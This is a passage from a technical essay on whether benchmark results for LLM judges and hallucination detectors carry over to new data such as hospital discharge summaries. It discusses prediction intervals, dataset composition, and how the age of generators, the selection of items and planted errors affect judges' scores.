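Even this wide interval may be too optimistic. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated collections of 3 to 100 studies. With few studies, many intervals covered nearly all possible new results, while others covered far fewer than 95%. Average coverage could still be close to 95%, but someone with a single interval from six datasets can't tell whether it covers too much or too little.

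All of this assumes that the datasets resemble random draws from a collection that includes the new one. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, which applies the interval to models that predict patients' outcomes, describes the target as "a new but similar study". Convenience sampling breaks this assumption, because datasets that are easy to get are often in English and often share sources. The six datasets in SummaC share two news collections, so the spread between them shows how much a detector's accuracy varies across projects that annotated English news summaries. It doesn't show how much further the accuracy might fall on German medical letters, so the interval is probably too narrow for the hospital.

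More varied datasets still help. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. They pooled nine of these to ask how reliably a set of benchmarks ranks the underlying models. Leaving aside the effects of the software through which the models act, the noise in a ranking is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{benchmark}}}{n_b} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{N}$$

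Here $\sigma^2_{\text{benchmark}}$ measures how much the models' relative strengths change from one benchmark to another, and $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}$ how much they change from task to task. The number of benchmarks is $n_b$ and the total number of tasks is $N$. Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks reduces the first term but not the second. Hardy and colleagues project that reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, would rise from 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine, for the same number of tasks. They assume the benchmarks are equally informative draws from current agent tests, and they warn that success on similar new tasks doesn't show that a benchmark represents real use.

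The same arithmetic applies to anything a test has few examples of, including judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 verdicts to measure how finely LLM judges can rank other systems. If one judge scores every answer, adding questions can't remove that judge's own biases. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversation tasks, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77. One judge could not reach a slightly higher reliability target with any number of questions. This limit nearly disappeared when the judges compared pairs of answers in both orders, so its severity depends on the scoring method.

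### Several pairs from one context

Within a single dataset, pairs that share a text count for less than independent ones. A rough formula for their effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(c-1)\,r}$$

where $c$ is the average number of pairs per text and $r$ is the correlation between results on pairs that share a text. The conciseness split for summaries in ContextualJudgeBench has 244 pairs from 117 texts, so $c$ is about 2.1. If the results are unrelated, all 244 pairs count in full. If pairs from one text always succeed or fail together, only 117 count. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 158, and the margin of error on o1's 27.0% grows from 5.6 points to 6.9.

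Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this correlation from the results themselves. He adds that published margins of error for reading comprehension tests, where several questions share a passage, are probably too narrow. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas, including the clustered ones, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items. ContextualJudgeBench's splits have about 250 pairs each, which is close to that limit.

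### How much judges vary between datasets

The six accuracies above are invented, but measured results vary at least as much. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison across datasets in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH (a separate project from Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench), contains 20 datasets with human judgments and more than 70,000 items in total. The datasets cover translation, summaries, dialogue, reasoning, grammar and safety, and range in size from 52 recipes to almost 20,000 translated sentences. Experts labelled some and crowd workers labelled others. The researchers gave 11 language models the original annotators' instructions wherever they could find them, and measured agreement using Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for graded scores. Spearman's correlation is 1 when two raters put the items in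 the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

These are some of the results for GPT-4o, which had the highest average correlation on graded scores:

| Dataset | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural part | Which answer follows the instruction | κ = 0.84 |
| QAGS | Faithfulness of one-sentence summaries | κ = 0.72 |
| Topical Chat | Quality of replies in a conversation | κ = 0.05 |
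| DICES-990 | Safety of a chatbot's replies | κ = −0.24 |
| ROSCOE, mathematics | Quality of reasoning | Spearman 0.82 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | Spearman 0.35 |
| WMT 2023, Chinese to English | Quality of translations | Spearman 0.17 |

The result on QAGS is almost as high as the estimated ceiling of 0.74 for a single human rater. Someone who tested GPT-4o only on QAGS would have concluded that it could replace an annotator. Across the 17 sets of categorical labels, GPT-4o's kappa averages 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.32. The formula above gives a prediction interval from about −0.4 to 1.0, so the average is almost useless for predicting agreement on an eighteenth set. The interval is rough because several of the sets come from the same project.

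Some of this spread comes from labels and procedures. On DICES, the models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe", so they may have used a different threshold for safety than the annotators did. On a medical dataset, they often gave explanations instead of ratings, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid answers with random ones. But the models also agreed less with people about text written by models than about text written by humans, which is a bad sign for LLM judges because they are mainly used to assess other models. The researchers acknowledge that they did not reassess the quality of the datasets they reused or how well those datasets represent real tasks.

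The models in that study date from 2024. Newer judges are better, but their results still depend heavily on the benchmark. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges, including models from early 2026, on three public benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labelled by experts according to preference, JudgeBench its 350 pairs with answer keys, and RewardBench 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. These are the kappas and ranks of five of the judges:

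| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (joint 4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

Llama drops 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, although the abstract of Norman and colleagues' paper gives the largest shift as 14. They also count Claude Opus 4.6 among the top three on every benchmark, but by the kappas they list, only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks that high on all of them.

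The judges, ranked by kappa, come in a similar order on JudgeBench and RewardBench (Spearman correlation 0.89), but their order on MT-Bench has a correlation of only about 0.51 with either. One likely reason is that MT-Bench's labels record which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench's record which answer was right. Another is that the 21 judges' kappas are close together on MT-Bench, ranging from 0.376 to 0.511, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Neighbours in the MT-Bench ranking differ by 0.6 points on average, too little for 2,391 comparisons to settle their order.

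*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that no judge came first on all four of its datasets. The largest Qwen3 model it tested beat the smallest by more than 21 points on LLMBar, which contains answers designed to fool judges. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest model was one point behind, which is within the margin of error. By contrast, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports that two Qwen3 models and a reward model kept the same order on five preference benchmarks. The reward model was always well ahead, but its accuracy ranged from 97.6% on RewardBench to 76.4% on JudgeBench.

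### Which conclusions carry over best

The safest conclusion to draw from reused data is that a judge can make a particular mistake. For example, if the gold labels are right and a judge prefers an invented answer to a supported one, that judge can make this mistake whatever the mix of cases in other data. The conclusion applies to the version and prompt that the researchers tested, and it matters only to users whose data contain such cases. It doesn't show how often the judge will make the mistake.

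A ranking of judges may not carry over to other data, but it often carries over better than their scores. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) changed the mix of items in two older language tests and found that this affected the ranking of models less than their accuracy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes a similar view of ImageNet, an image recognition test. Scores on ImageNet don't transfer reliably to other image tests, but models that do better on it also tend to do better elsewhere. In *SHELF* (2026), 24 models ranked similarly on a synthetic test of classifying books by subject and on two collections of real books. None of these studies tested judges, and the results of Norman and colleagues show that the agreement can be much weaker when the labels mean different things.

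A ranking of judges is most likely to carry over to other data when one judge leads by a wide margin on every case type in the benchmark. Case types missing from the benchmark can still reverse the ranking, but the wider the lead, the larger the advantage a trailing judge would need on them. Suppose a benchmark covers 70% of a hospital's cases, and judge A scores 10 points higher than judge B on those cases. That lead adds seven points to A's overall margin, so B would have to score more than 23 points higher on the remaining 30% to overtake A. If A's lead were only two points, a five-point advantage would be enough.

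The absolute score carries over least reliably, because any change in the mix of examples, their difficulty or their labels can change it, even if the judges' ranking stays the same. The hospital could reasonably use results on LLM-AggreFact to decide which judges to try first. But it would have to label a sample of its own summaries to estimate how many unfaithful ones its chosen judge will miss.

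## What do the source datasets leave out?

Before labelling anything, a hospital can find some of the ways its own summaries differ from a benchmark's texts by checking how researchers made the source datasets. Labelling is slow, so dataset builders tend to pick texts that annotators can read quickly and understand without special training. Every benchmark that reuses the labels also reuses that selection of texts.

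One of the main sources is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), in which people marked the unsupported parts of answers that models wrote from a supplied text. Another is *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which collected QA-Feedback to train a model on detailed criticism instead of overall preferences. A third is *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a way of scoring summaries with a language model and tested it on human labels from two older datasets, FRANK and REALSumm.

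| | RAGTruth | QA-Feedback | FineSurE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2023 | 2024, with labels from 2020 and 2021 |
| Task | Answering questions, describing businesses, summarizing news | Answering ambiguous questions | Summarizing news |
| Topics | Daily life, restaurants and nightlife, news | Wikipedia | CNN/DailyMail and XSum |
| Context | 381 words on average, at most 1,749 | Input limit of 1,024 tokens | Single news articles |
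| Generators | Six language models from 2023 | One fine-tuned T5-large | Nine older systems (FRANK) and 25 (REALSumm) |
| Who labelled | Two hired annotators per answer | 15 selected crowd workers | Three annotators |
| What they labelled | Unsupported passages, of four types | Irrelevant, repeated or unsupported passages, and missing information | Errors in each sentence (FRANK), key facts present (REALSumm) |

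All three are in English. ContextualJudgeBench probably also includes FRANK's labels, which several earlier benchmarks share, since Xu and colleagues list FineSurE among the sources of their faithfulness pairs.

The model that generated QA-Feedback's answers dates from 2019 and often copied from the passages it was given. When asked where the flat iron cut of meat comes from, it repeated four sentences of an encyclopedia entry almost word for word, including one about restaurant prices. Workers found information missing from 75% of the answers they checked. A current model is unlikely to answer like this, so a judge that detects these faults may not help with the faults of newer models.

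ContextualJudgeBench's other main sources add variety. According to Xu and colleagues, UniSumEval and LongformFact (a set of labelled summaries of long documents) cover diverse fields and include both general and topic-specific requests. InstruSum has summaries written to a user's instructions, and LFRQA comes from a test of how well question-answering systems handle different fields.

### RAGTruth in detail

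Many tests depend on RAGTruth. It is part of LLM-AggreFact and ContextualJudgeBench, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still used it as a test set in September 2026. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues write in *CORTEX* (2026) that they know of no other public dataset of answers based on retrieved text with human error annotations fine enough to test detectors token by token.

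The dataset has 2,965 prompts. Six models answered each one, for a total of 17,790 answers:

| Task | Prompts | Average context (words) | Unfaithful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 989 | 243 | 29.1% |
| Business descriptions | 1,033 | 354 | 68.6% |
| News from CNN/DailyMail | 628 | 648 | 30.9% |
| Recent news | 315 | 369 | 27.6% |

Niu and colleagues narrowed the material to make annotation easier. They kept only the MS MARCO questions about daily life, with three passages for each. The business data, from the review site Yelp, cover restaurants and nightlife and include eight types of information, such as parking and Wi-Fi.

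The six models in RAGTruth were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The two OpenAI models wrote a third of the answers but only 807 of the 7,664 unfaithful ones, or about 11%. A judge's success at catching errors in RAGTruth therefore depends mostly on how well it catches errors made by open models from 2023.

More than half of the unfaithful answers (4,254) are business descriptions, so a detector can score well by recognizing that type of answer. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that labels every business description unfaithful and every other answer faithful. On answers from the smallest Llama 2 model, the rule had an AUC of 0.71. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, and guessing gives 0.5. ReDeEP, a leading detector that examines a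 model's internal activity, scored 0.73 to 0.75.

On the full dataset, the same rule correctly labels 4,254 of the 7,664 unfaithful answers and 8,182 of the 10,126 faithful ones, a balanced accuracy of about 68% without using the text of the answers. Niu and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting results for each task. Anyone relying on a pooled RAGTruth score needs the same breakdown.

### Topics and lengths in ContextualJudgeBench

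Because it has many sources, ContextualJudgeBench covers more topics than RAGTruth does, but some of them only thinly. The last column of this table gives the 95% margin of error for a judge that gets half of a topic's pairs right:

| Topic of the context | Share | Pairs (approx.) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 26.5% | 530 | 4 points |
| Search results | 20.0% | 400 | 5 points |
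| Stack Exchange (online question forums) | 18.0% | 360 | 5 points |
| News | 17.2% | 344 | 5 points |
| Dialogue | 8.4% | 168 | 8 points |
| Meetings | 2.9% | 58 | 13 points |
| Medical | 2.5% | 50 | 14 points |

These shares add up to 95.5%, which leaves about 90 pairs without a listed topic. The medical pairs are the closest match for the hospital. If a judge got half of them right, its true accuracy on such pairs could be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

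The contexts average about 1,050 tokens, but the longest has nearly 10,000. The average ranges from 414 tokens for faithfulness in questions to 1,754 for faithfulness in summaries.

Xu and colleagues report that longer contexts and longer answers together make judging harder. For answers above 256 tokens, the average consistent accuracy of six strong judges fell from 58% with the shortest contexts to 21% with the longest. For the shortest answers, it rose from 57% to 64%. The drop for long answers may have more to do with the criterion than with length. The conciseness pairs for questions have by far the longest answers, and the six judges did worst on them.

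### A review of 23 benchmarks

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, published a wider audit in May 2026. They reviewed 23 benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, a term that covers unfaithful, invented and inconsistent statements. They argue that a good benchmark should have:

1. natural errors, which they found harder to detect than planted ones
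2. test labels that people have verified
3. tasks with long contexts
4. training labels that contain realistic mistakes
5. both statements that contradict the context and statements that it doesn't support
6. answers from several models
7. several subject areas

None of the 23 met all seven criteria. This is less serious than it sounds for someone choosing a judge, because the largest gap Chen and colleagues identify is in the fourth criterion, which mainly matters for training detectors. A benchmark could fail that criterion and still be a good test. The list also omits things that matter to the hospital, including languages and completeness, and Chen and colleagues say it isn't exhaustive. They built their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, to satisfy all seven criteria.

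### Languages other than English

Newer datasets cover judging in other languages. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists several multilingual benchmarks, including M-RewardBench, which translates RewardBench's preference pairs and covers 23 languages, and MENLO, which has human ratings in 47 language varieties. The paper's own benchmark, from November 2026, has 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer or marked a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

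Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges using macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance over the three possible verdicts so that a common verdict doesn't dominate the score. The median judge scored 56.2 in Hindi and between 35.4 and 44.5 in the other six languages, including English. Scores may be higher in Hindi partly because most judges choose ties too rarely, and Hindi had few ties. Annotators called the two answers equally natural in only 2.5% of the Hindi pairs, compared with 95.1% of the French ones.

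Mikhailov and colleagues point out that language alone can't explain the differences. English has 125 requests, some of them of different kinds, with answers from older models, while each other language has only 19 or 20 requests. Only one annotator labelled each pair, though a second person reviewed the result, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from individual taste.

PRIMEAPE also gives no direct evidence about faithfulness outside English. Its requests in the other languages average 11 to 15 words, so they contain no document to check an answer against. A judge may well be less accurate on German discharge letters than on English ones, but this benchmark can't measure the difference.

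### Expert fields

Several datasets go beyond everyday topics. TRIVIA+ includes questions about medical documents, DelucionQA has human-labelled answers based on car manuals, LLM-AggreFact includes expert questions, and one benchmark covers Australian criminal law.

Specialized content plausibly affects judges' scores, but the effect is hard to isolate because these datasets also differ in length, generators and labelling. The labels themselves may be wrong where annotators lack expertise. For example, an annotator with a degree in English might mark a summary as unfaithful because it uses a drug's brand name where the letter has the generic name. A judge that recognized the two as the same drug would then be marked wrong.

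### Long and conflicting contexts

The contexts in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Those in the question-answering part of RAGTruth average 1,300. A few very long texts account for much of this difference. The median in TRIVIA+ is 2,800 characters, slightly less than the median in Dolly, a small earlier benchmark whose average is 3,100.

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, was worse at detecting unfaithful answers in TRIVIA+ when the context exceeded 5,000 characters. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful answers that were flagged. Its F1 was 0.71 for contexts under 1,000 characters, 0.72 for those up to 5,000, and 0.62 for longer ones. The F1 of a smaller model fine-tuned for the task fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

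Length may not be the only cause. The contexts come from five different question sets, so the long ones probably differ in subject too, and F1 changes with the share of unfaithful answers in each group. The labels also become less reliable as contexts get longer. Chen and colleagues' annotators were individually right only about 77% of the time after training, which the researchers attribute to the long contexts, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.46. They compensated by collecting up to six votes per sentence, but some of the judge's apparent errors may still be errors in the labels. The size of the drop may also differ for current judges, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model and 5,000 characters is only about 900 words.

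The correct verdict is harder to define when a context contradicts itself. Suppose an admission note lists a blood thinner and a later note records that the doctors stopped it. A summary that lists the drug as current medication agrees with the first note and conflicts with the second. Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines, annotators should weigh the source, date and authority of conflicting material, but they can still reach different verdicts. None of the judge scores discussed so far are broken down for such cases, so an effect on accuracy is suspected but not measured.

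### Tables and code

RAGTruth's business descriptions are partly based on structured data with named fields, some of which are empty. Models often treat an empty field as "no", and annotators marked the resulting statements as unfaithful because an empty field supports neither "yes" nor "no". A hospital might prefer a different rule for a blank allergy field, or it might agree that treating the blank as "no" is a serious mistake.

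Niu and colleagues' results show that a good score on such data can be misleading. GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 of 78.3% on business descriptions, compared with 45.6% on questions and 47.6% on news. It caught every unfaithful description, but only 64.3% of the descriptions it flagged were unfaithful. Across the whole dataset, 68.6% of descriptions are unfaithful, so the model was probably flagging nearly every description. This is an old result about one kind of record, so it is weak evidence of how current judges handle laboratory tables.

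For code, CodeJudgeBench and JudgeBench test whether judges can recognize a correct program. The equivalent of faithfulness would be checking whether an explanation of a program matches the code, which is a different skill.

### Conversations and tool use

ContextualJudgeBench's dialogue and meeting categories are named for the type of context, so they mostly test summaries of conversations. They don't test whether the tenth reply in a conversation is faithful to a document the user supplied at the start. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRIVIA+ has no multi-turn conversations either. Topical Chat does contain conversational replies, but its labels concern the quality of those replies.

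An agent's context can also include search results, files and error messages from many steps. Later steps can make some of this material out of date, so a judge checking the agent's final report has to work out what still applies. Judges would probably find this harder than checking a summary of one article, but scores on these source datasets can't show whether they do.

### Current generators

Researchers have added some newer answers to the old datasets. *LUMINA* (2025) used an extended version of RAGTruth's test set that includes labelled answers from Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. But even new benchmarks tend to contain old answers. TRIVIA+ came out in May 2026 with answers from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed large model, none of them newer than 2024. For most of its English requests, PRIMEAPE reused another project's published answers, including some from GPT-4.

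Judge benchmarks will always lag behind generators to some extent, because people need time to label the answers. The delay matters to the hospital if newer models make different mistakes, or make the same mistakes in a form that is harder for judges to detect.

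## Do results on older or planted errors hold for the errors current models make?

In the 2023 version of the AggreFact paper, Tang and colleagues examined whether errors become harder to detect as summarization models improve. They suspected that detectors had mainly become better at catching the mistakes of outdated models, so they grouped the summaries in AggreFact's nine datasets by the model that wrote them. The oldest group comes from systems that predate the Transformer, the middle group from early Transformers such as GPT-2, and the newest from BART, PEGASUS and T5, the leading summarizers of the time.

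They tested nine detection methods, five built on small trained models and four on prompts for ChatGPT. One of the trained methods, QAFactEval, generates questions from a summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. These are the balanced accuracies of five methods on the oldest and newest groups:

| Method | CNN/DailyMail, oldest | CNN/DailyMail, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, newest |
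|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 63.7% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, yes-or-no verdict | 74.3% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 62.6% |
| ChatGPT, score out of 100 | 71.0% | 48.0% | 61.5% | 53.6% |

All nine methods did worse on the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries than on the oldest. Tang and colleagues put the average drop at about 10 points, though the nine scores they list give about 13. QAFactEval fell from first to fifth in the ranking, and QuestEval rose from last to third.

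Their explanation is that the old systems made obvious errors, such as repeating themselves. Old summaries make up about 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test items, so a pooled score mostly measures how well a method catches those errors. Researchers had reported progress on the pooled SummaC benchmark with SummaC-Conv, QAFactEval and the ChatGPT methods, but these methods showed no similar gains on the newest summaries.

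On XSum, however, six of the eight methods with results for both groups did better on the newest summaries than on the oldest. XSum summaries reword their articles more and contain more errors, so even the old ones may have been hard to check.

The size of the drop also depends on how testers set the cutoff that turns a method's score into a verdict. QAFactEval scored 61.6% with a separate cutoff for each dataset and 67.8% with a single cutoff for all the newest summaries. The study is good evidence that a pooled score can hide a weakness on newer text, but it doesn't show that detection always becomes harder as generators improve.

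### Summaries that detectors disagreed about

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked the unsupported parts of 660 summaries, ten for each of 66 passages. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of twelve detectors, reached a balanced accuracy of 57.65%, not far above guessing.

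This looks like a further drop from AggreFact's newest group, but the researchers deliberately chose difficult items. They ran five detectors on a large collection of summaries and kept passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of each passage's ten summaries. They reasoned that annotators' time is expensive and that software can already catch obvious errors.

This kind of selection lowers scores regardless of how old the generators are. If a benchmark contains only summaries on which two detectors disagree about faithfulness, exactly one detector is right about each summary. Their balanced accuracies must therefore average 50%, even if both are right 95% of the time on ordinary summaries. FaithBench's rule is less extreme because it uses five detectors and keeps some summaries on which they agree. GPT-4 Turbo wasn't one of the five, so the rule doesn't directly lower its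 score, but a summary that divides five detectors will probably be difficult for a sixth.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, provide a way to compare the effects of age and selection, because they ran the same judges on several datasets. These are balanced accuracies with one of their prompts:

| Judge | AggreFact, newest group | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meeting summaries | FaithBench |
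|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators from | about 2020 | 2023 | 2023 | mostly 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2% | 81.3% | 73.6% | 58.8% |

All three judges did slightly better on RAGTruth's summaries than on AggreFact's, although the models that wrote RAGTruth's were about three years newer. The judges other than GPT-4o did worse on TofuEval, but still much better than on FaithBench. Bao and colleagues used GPT-4o as one of five detectors to choose FaithBench's passages, which lowered its score on that benchmark. o3-mini was not one of the detectors, and it scored almost the same.

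Selection is therefore the more likely cause of most of the drop, though the table isn't proof. FaithBench also includes passages written to trick models, for example by combining facts about two people in the same profession, and its annotators may have been stricter. Separating these causes would take a random sample of summaries by the same ten models, labelled by the same people. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of generators and detectors apply only to difficult cases.

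Vectara, which led both projects, sells hallucination detection and benefits if customers see the problem as unsolved. But its own detectors also did badly, with the best scoring 55.7% on FaithBench.

### Showing the judge labelled answers

Tamber and colleagues also raised the scores on FaithBench with a method called FaithJudge. Before the judge assesses a summary, it is shown the other nine summaries of the same passage, with the annotators' marks and explanations. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best result without examples. It correctly flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. These figures exclude summaries that annotators considered borderline, and they come from a slightly larger version of the dataset.

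The labelled summaries show the judge how strict the annotators were and which details of this passage models tend to get wrong. If three earlier summaries confused the same two people, the judge can check for the same mistake in the next one.

That is useful to a developer who tests many models on a fixed set of passages, as Vectara does for its public ranking. A hospital's discharge letters are different each time, and nobody will have labelled nine summaries of a new one. Examples from other letters could convey the hospital's standards, but not the mistakes that summaries of the new letter are likely to contain. The 84% therefore doesn't estimate how well o3-mini would do on new passages. The 68.8% comes closer, but it applies to unusually difficult summaries.

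### Estimating a whole system's error rate

Developers often use a judge to estimate how many of a system's answers are unfaithful, without knowing which ones. The faithful answers it wrongly flags and the unfaithful ones it misses could cancel out, so a mediocre judge might still give a good estimate. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested this with five detectors on LLM-AggreFact, dividing its eleven datasets into fourteen.

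The two best detectors were GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B, a small model trained for fact-checking. Their average balanced accuracies were almost equal, at 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often flagged different statements. On five of the fourteen datasets, fewer than half of the flagged statements were flagged by both. On a dataset of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported statements and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-7B's figures were nearly the reverse.

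These differences matter for estimated error rates. If a system's true error rate is $e$, and a detector flags a share $d$ of its unfaithful answers and a share $f$ of its faithful ones, the estimate is

$$\hat e = d\,e + f\,(1-e)$$

Suppose a detector flags 70% of unfaithful answers and 10% of faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80%, and the share of answers it flags is used to estimate a system's error rate. If 40% of an older system's answers are unfaithful, the estimate is 34%. If 10% of a newer system's answers are unfaithful, the estimate is 16%. Because the detector underestimates the older system's error rate and overestimates the newer one's, the estimate falls by only about half when the true rate falls by three quarters.

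Godbole and Jia tested five detectors on TofuEval's summaries of interviews. All five had balanced accuracies between 68% and 72%, but three underestimated the systems' error rates and two overestimated them. GPT-4 Turbo's error-rate estimates were off by as much as 12.9 percentage points for single statements and 29.8 points for whole summaries. The gap is larger for summaries because one unsupported statement makes a summary unfaithful, so errors on individual statements add up. On RAGTruth, the detectors consistently overestimated error rates.

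The formula assumes that a detector is equally good at checking every generator's text, which isn't always true. In RAGTruth's recent news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the errors of small models by 7.3 points and those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 0.8. The small models made more errors, so with fixed $d$ and $f$ the overestimate should have been smaller for them. GPT-4 Turbo's $d$ or $f$ must therefore have differed between the two groups.

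One possible reason is that the detectors tended to accept statements that shared many word pairs with the source and reject those that shared few. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported statements that closely copied the source. They also rejected many supported statements that were heavily reworded. A newer generator that paraphrases well could therefore cause false alarms, and a summary that copies a letter but changes "improved" to "recovered" could pass.

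Comparisons between systems were more reliable. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of system pairs and Bespoke-7B misjudged 20%, but only about whether a difference was statistically significant. No detector ranked a significantly worse system significantly above a better one. A hospital could reasonably use such a detector to reject a much worse summarizer, but not to report how many summaries contain errors.

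### Errors in real conversations

The datasets discussed so far contain natural errors, but researchers supplied the requests that the models answered. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead uses 400 conversations from a public collection of people's chats with 25 models. Each conversation has two questions and two answers. Annotators found errors in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%).

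The best of six open models, Qwen3 32B, had an F1 of 63.91% when it saw one question and answer at a time. This was better than the roughly 48% that a rule flagging every answer would get, but the model missed more than a third of the errors. Majority votes of several models did no better, which suggests that the models often made the same mistakes.

The conversations in AuthenHallu are real, but they date from April to August 2023, so the answers are no more recent than RAGTruth's. Most of the errors also have little to do with a supplied text. Annotators classified 157 as false statements about the world, 85 as conflicts with the user's request, and only nine as conflicts with the rest of the conversation. The benchmark shows that open judges had trouble with ordinary chats, but it provides little evidence about checking a summary against a document.

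### Are planted errors easier to detect?

Many benchmarks contain deliberately planted errors. Chen and colleagues compared two collections of natural errors, RAGTruth's questions and their own TRIVIA+, with HaluEval, whose builders prompted GPT-3.5 to write incorrect answers. They trained a small classifier on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, without training it.

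| | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth questions (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, F1 | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, F1 | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| Trained classifier, balanced accuracy | 99.6% | about 81% | about 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, balanced accuracy | 81.5% | about 83% | about 77% |

The balanced accuracies in the last two rows can be calculated from the other figures that Chen and colleagues published. The table includes them because F1 depends on how common errors are, and half of HaluEval's answers are unfaithful, compared with about 18% of the RAGTruth answers in this test. This effect can be large. The detector in *Grounding Probes* (2026) separated faithful from unfaithful RAGTruth answers well, with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89, but its F1 was only about 0.40 for two generators that made errors in roughly 10% of their answers.

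With that effect removed, the classifier still did far better on planted errors. The judge's balanced accuracy, however, was about the same on HaluEval as on RAGTruth, and only a few points lower on TRIVIA+, which has much longer contexts. So something in HaluEval let a trained model identify almost every planted error, but an untrained judge didn't use it.

Planted errors are therefore a bigger problem for judges trained on them than for judges that work from a prompt. Planting may help explain why o1 scored higher for faithfulness on questions than on summaries in ContextualJudgeBench, but Chen and colleagues' results weaken that explanation by showing that planting doesn't always make an untrained judge's task easier. This comparison covers only one judge on three datasets that also differ in other ways, so it isn't conclusive.

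### What gives a planted error away

A model told to write a wrong answer may write differently from a model asked for a correct one. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested how well wording alone predicts the label by counting the distinctive words that the wrong answer shared with the reference answer. This score had an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, but about 0.50, the same as guessing, on two collections of freely written answers. The HaluEval result shows that a detector with access to the reference answer can succeed from wording alone, without checking any facts. It doesn't show that judges rely on wording, because they normally lack a reference answer.

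Length can also hint at which answer is unfaithful. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions, where both answers in a pair had the same question and source text. The unfaithful answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. A judge that always labeled the longer answer unfaithful would do well on such pairs.

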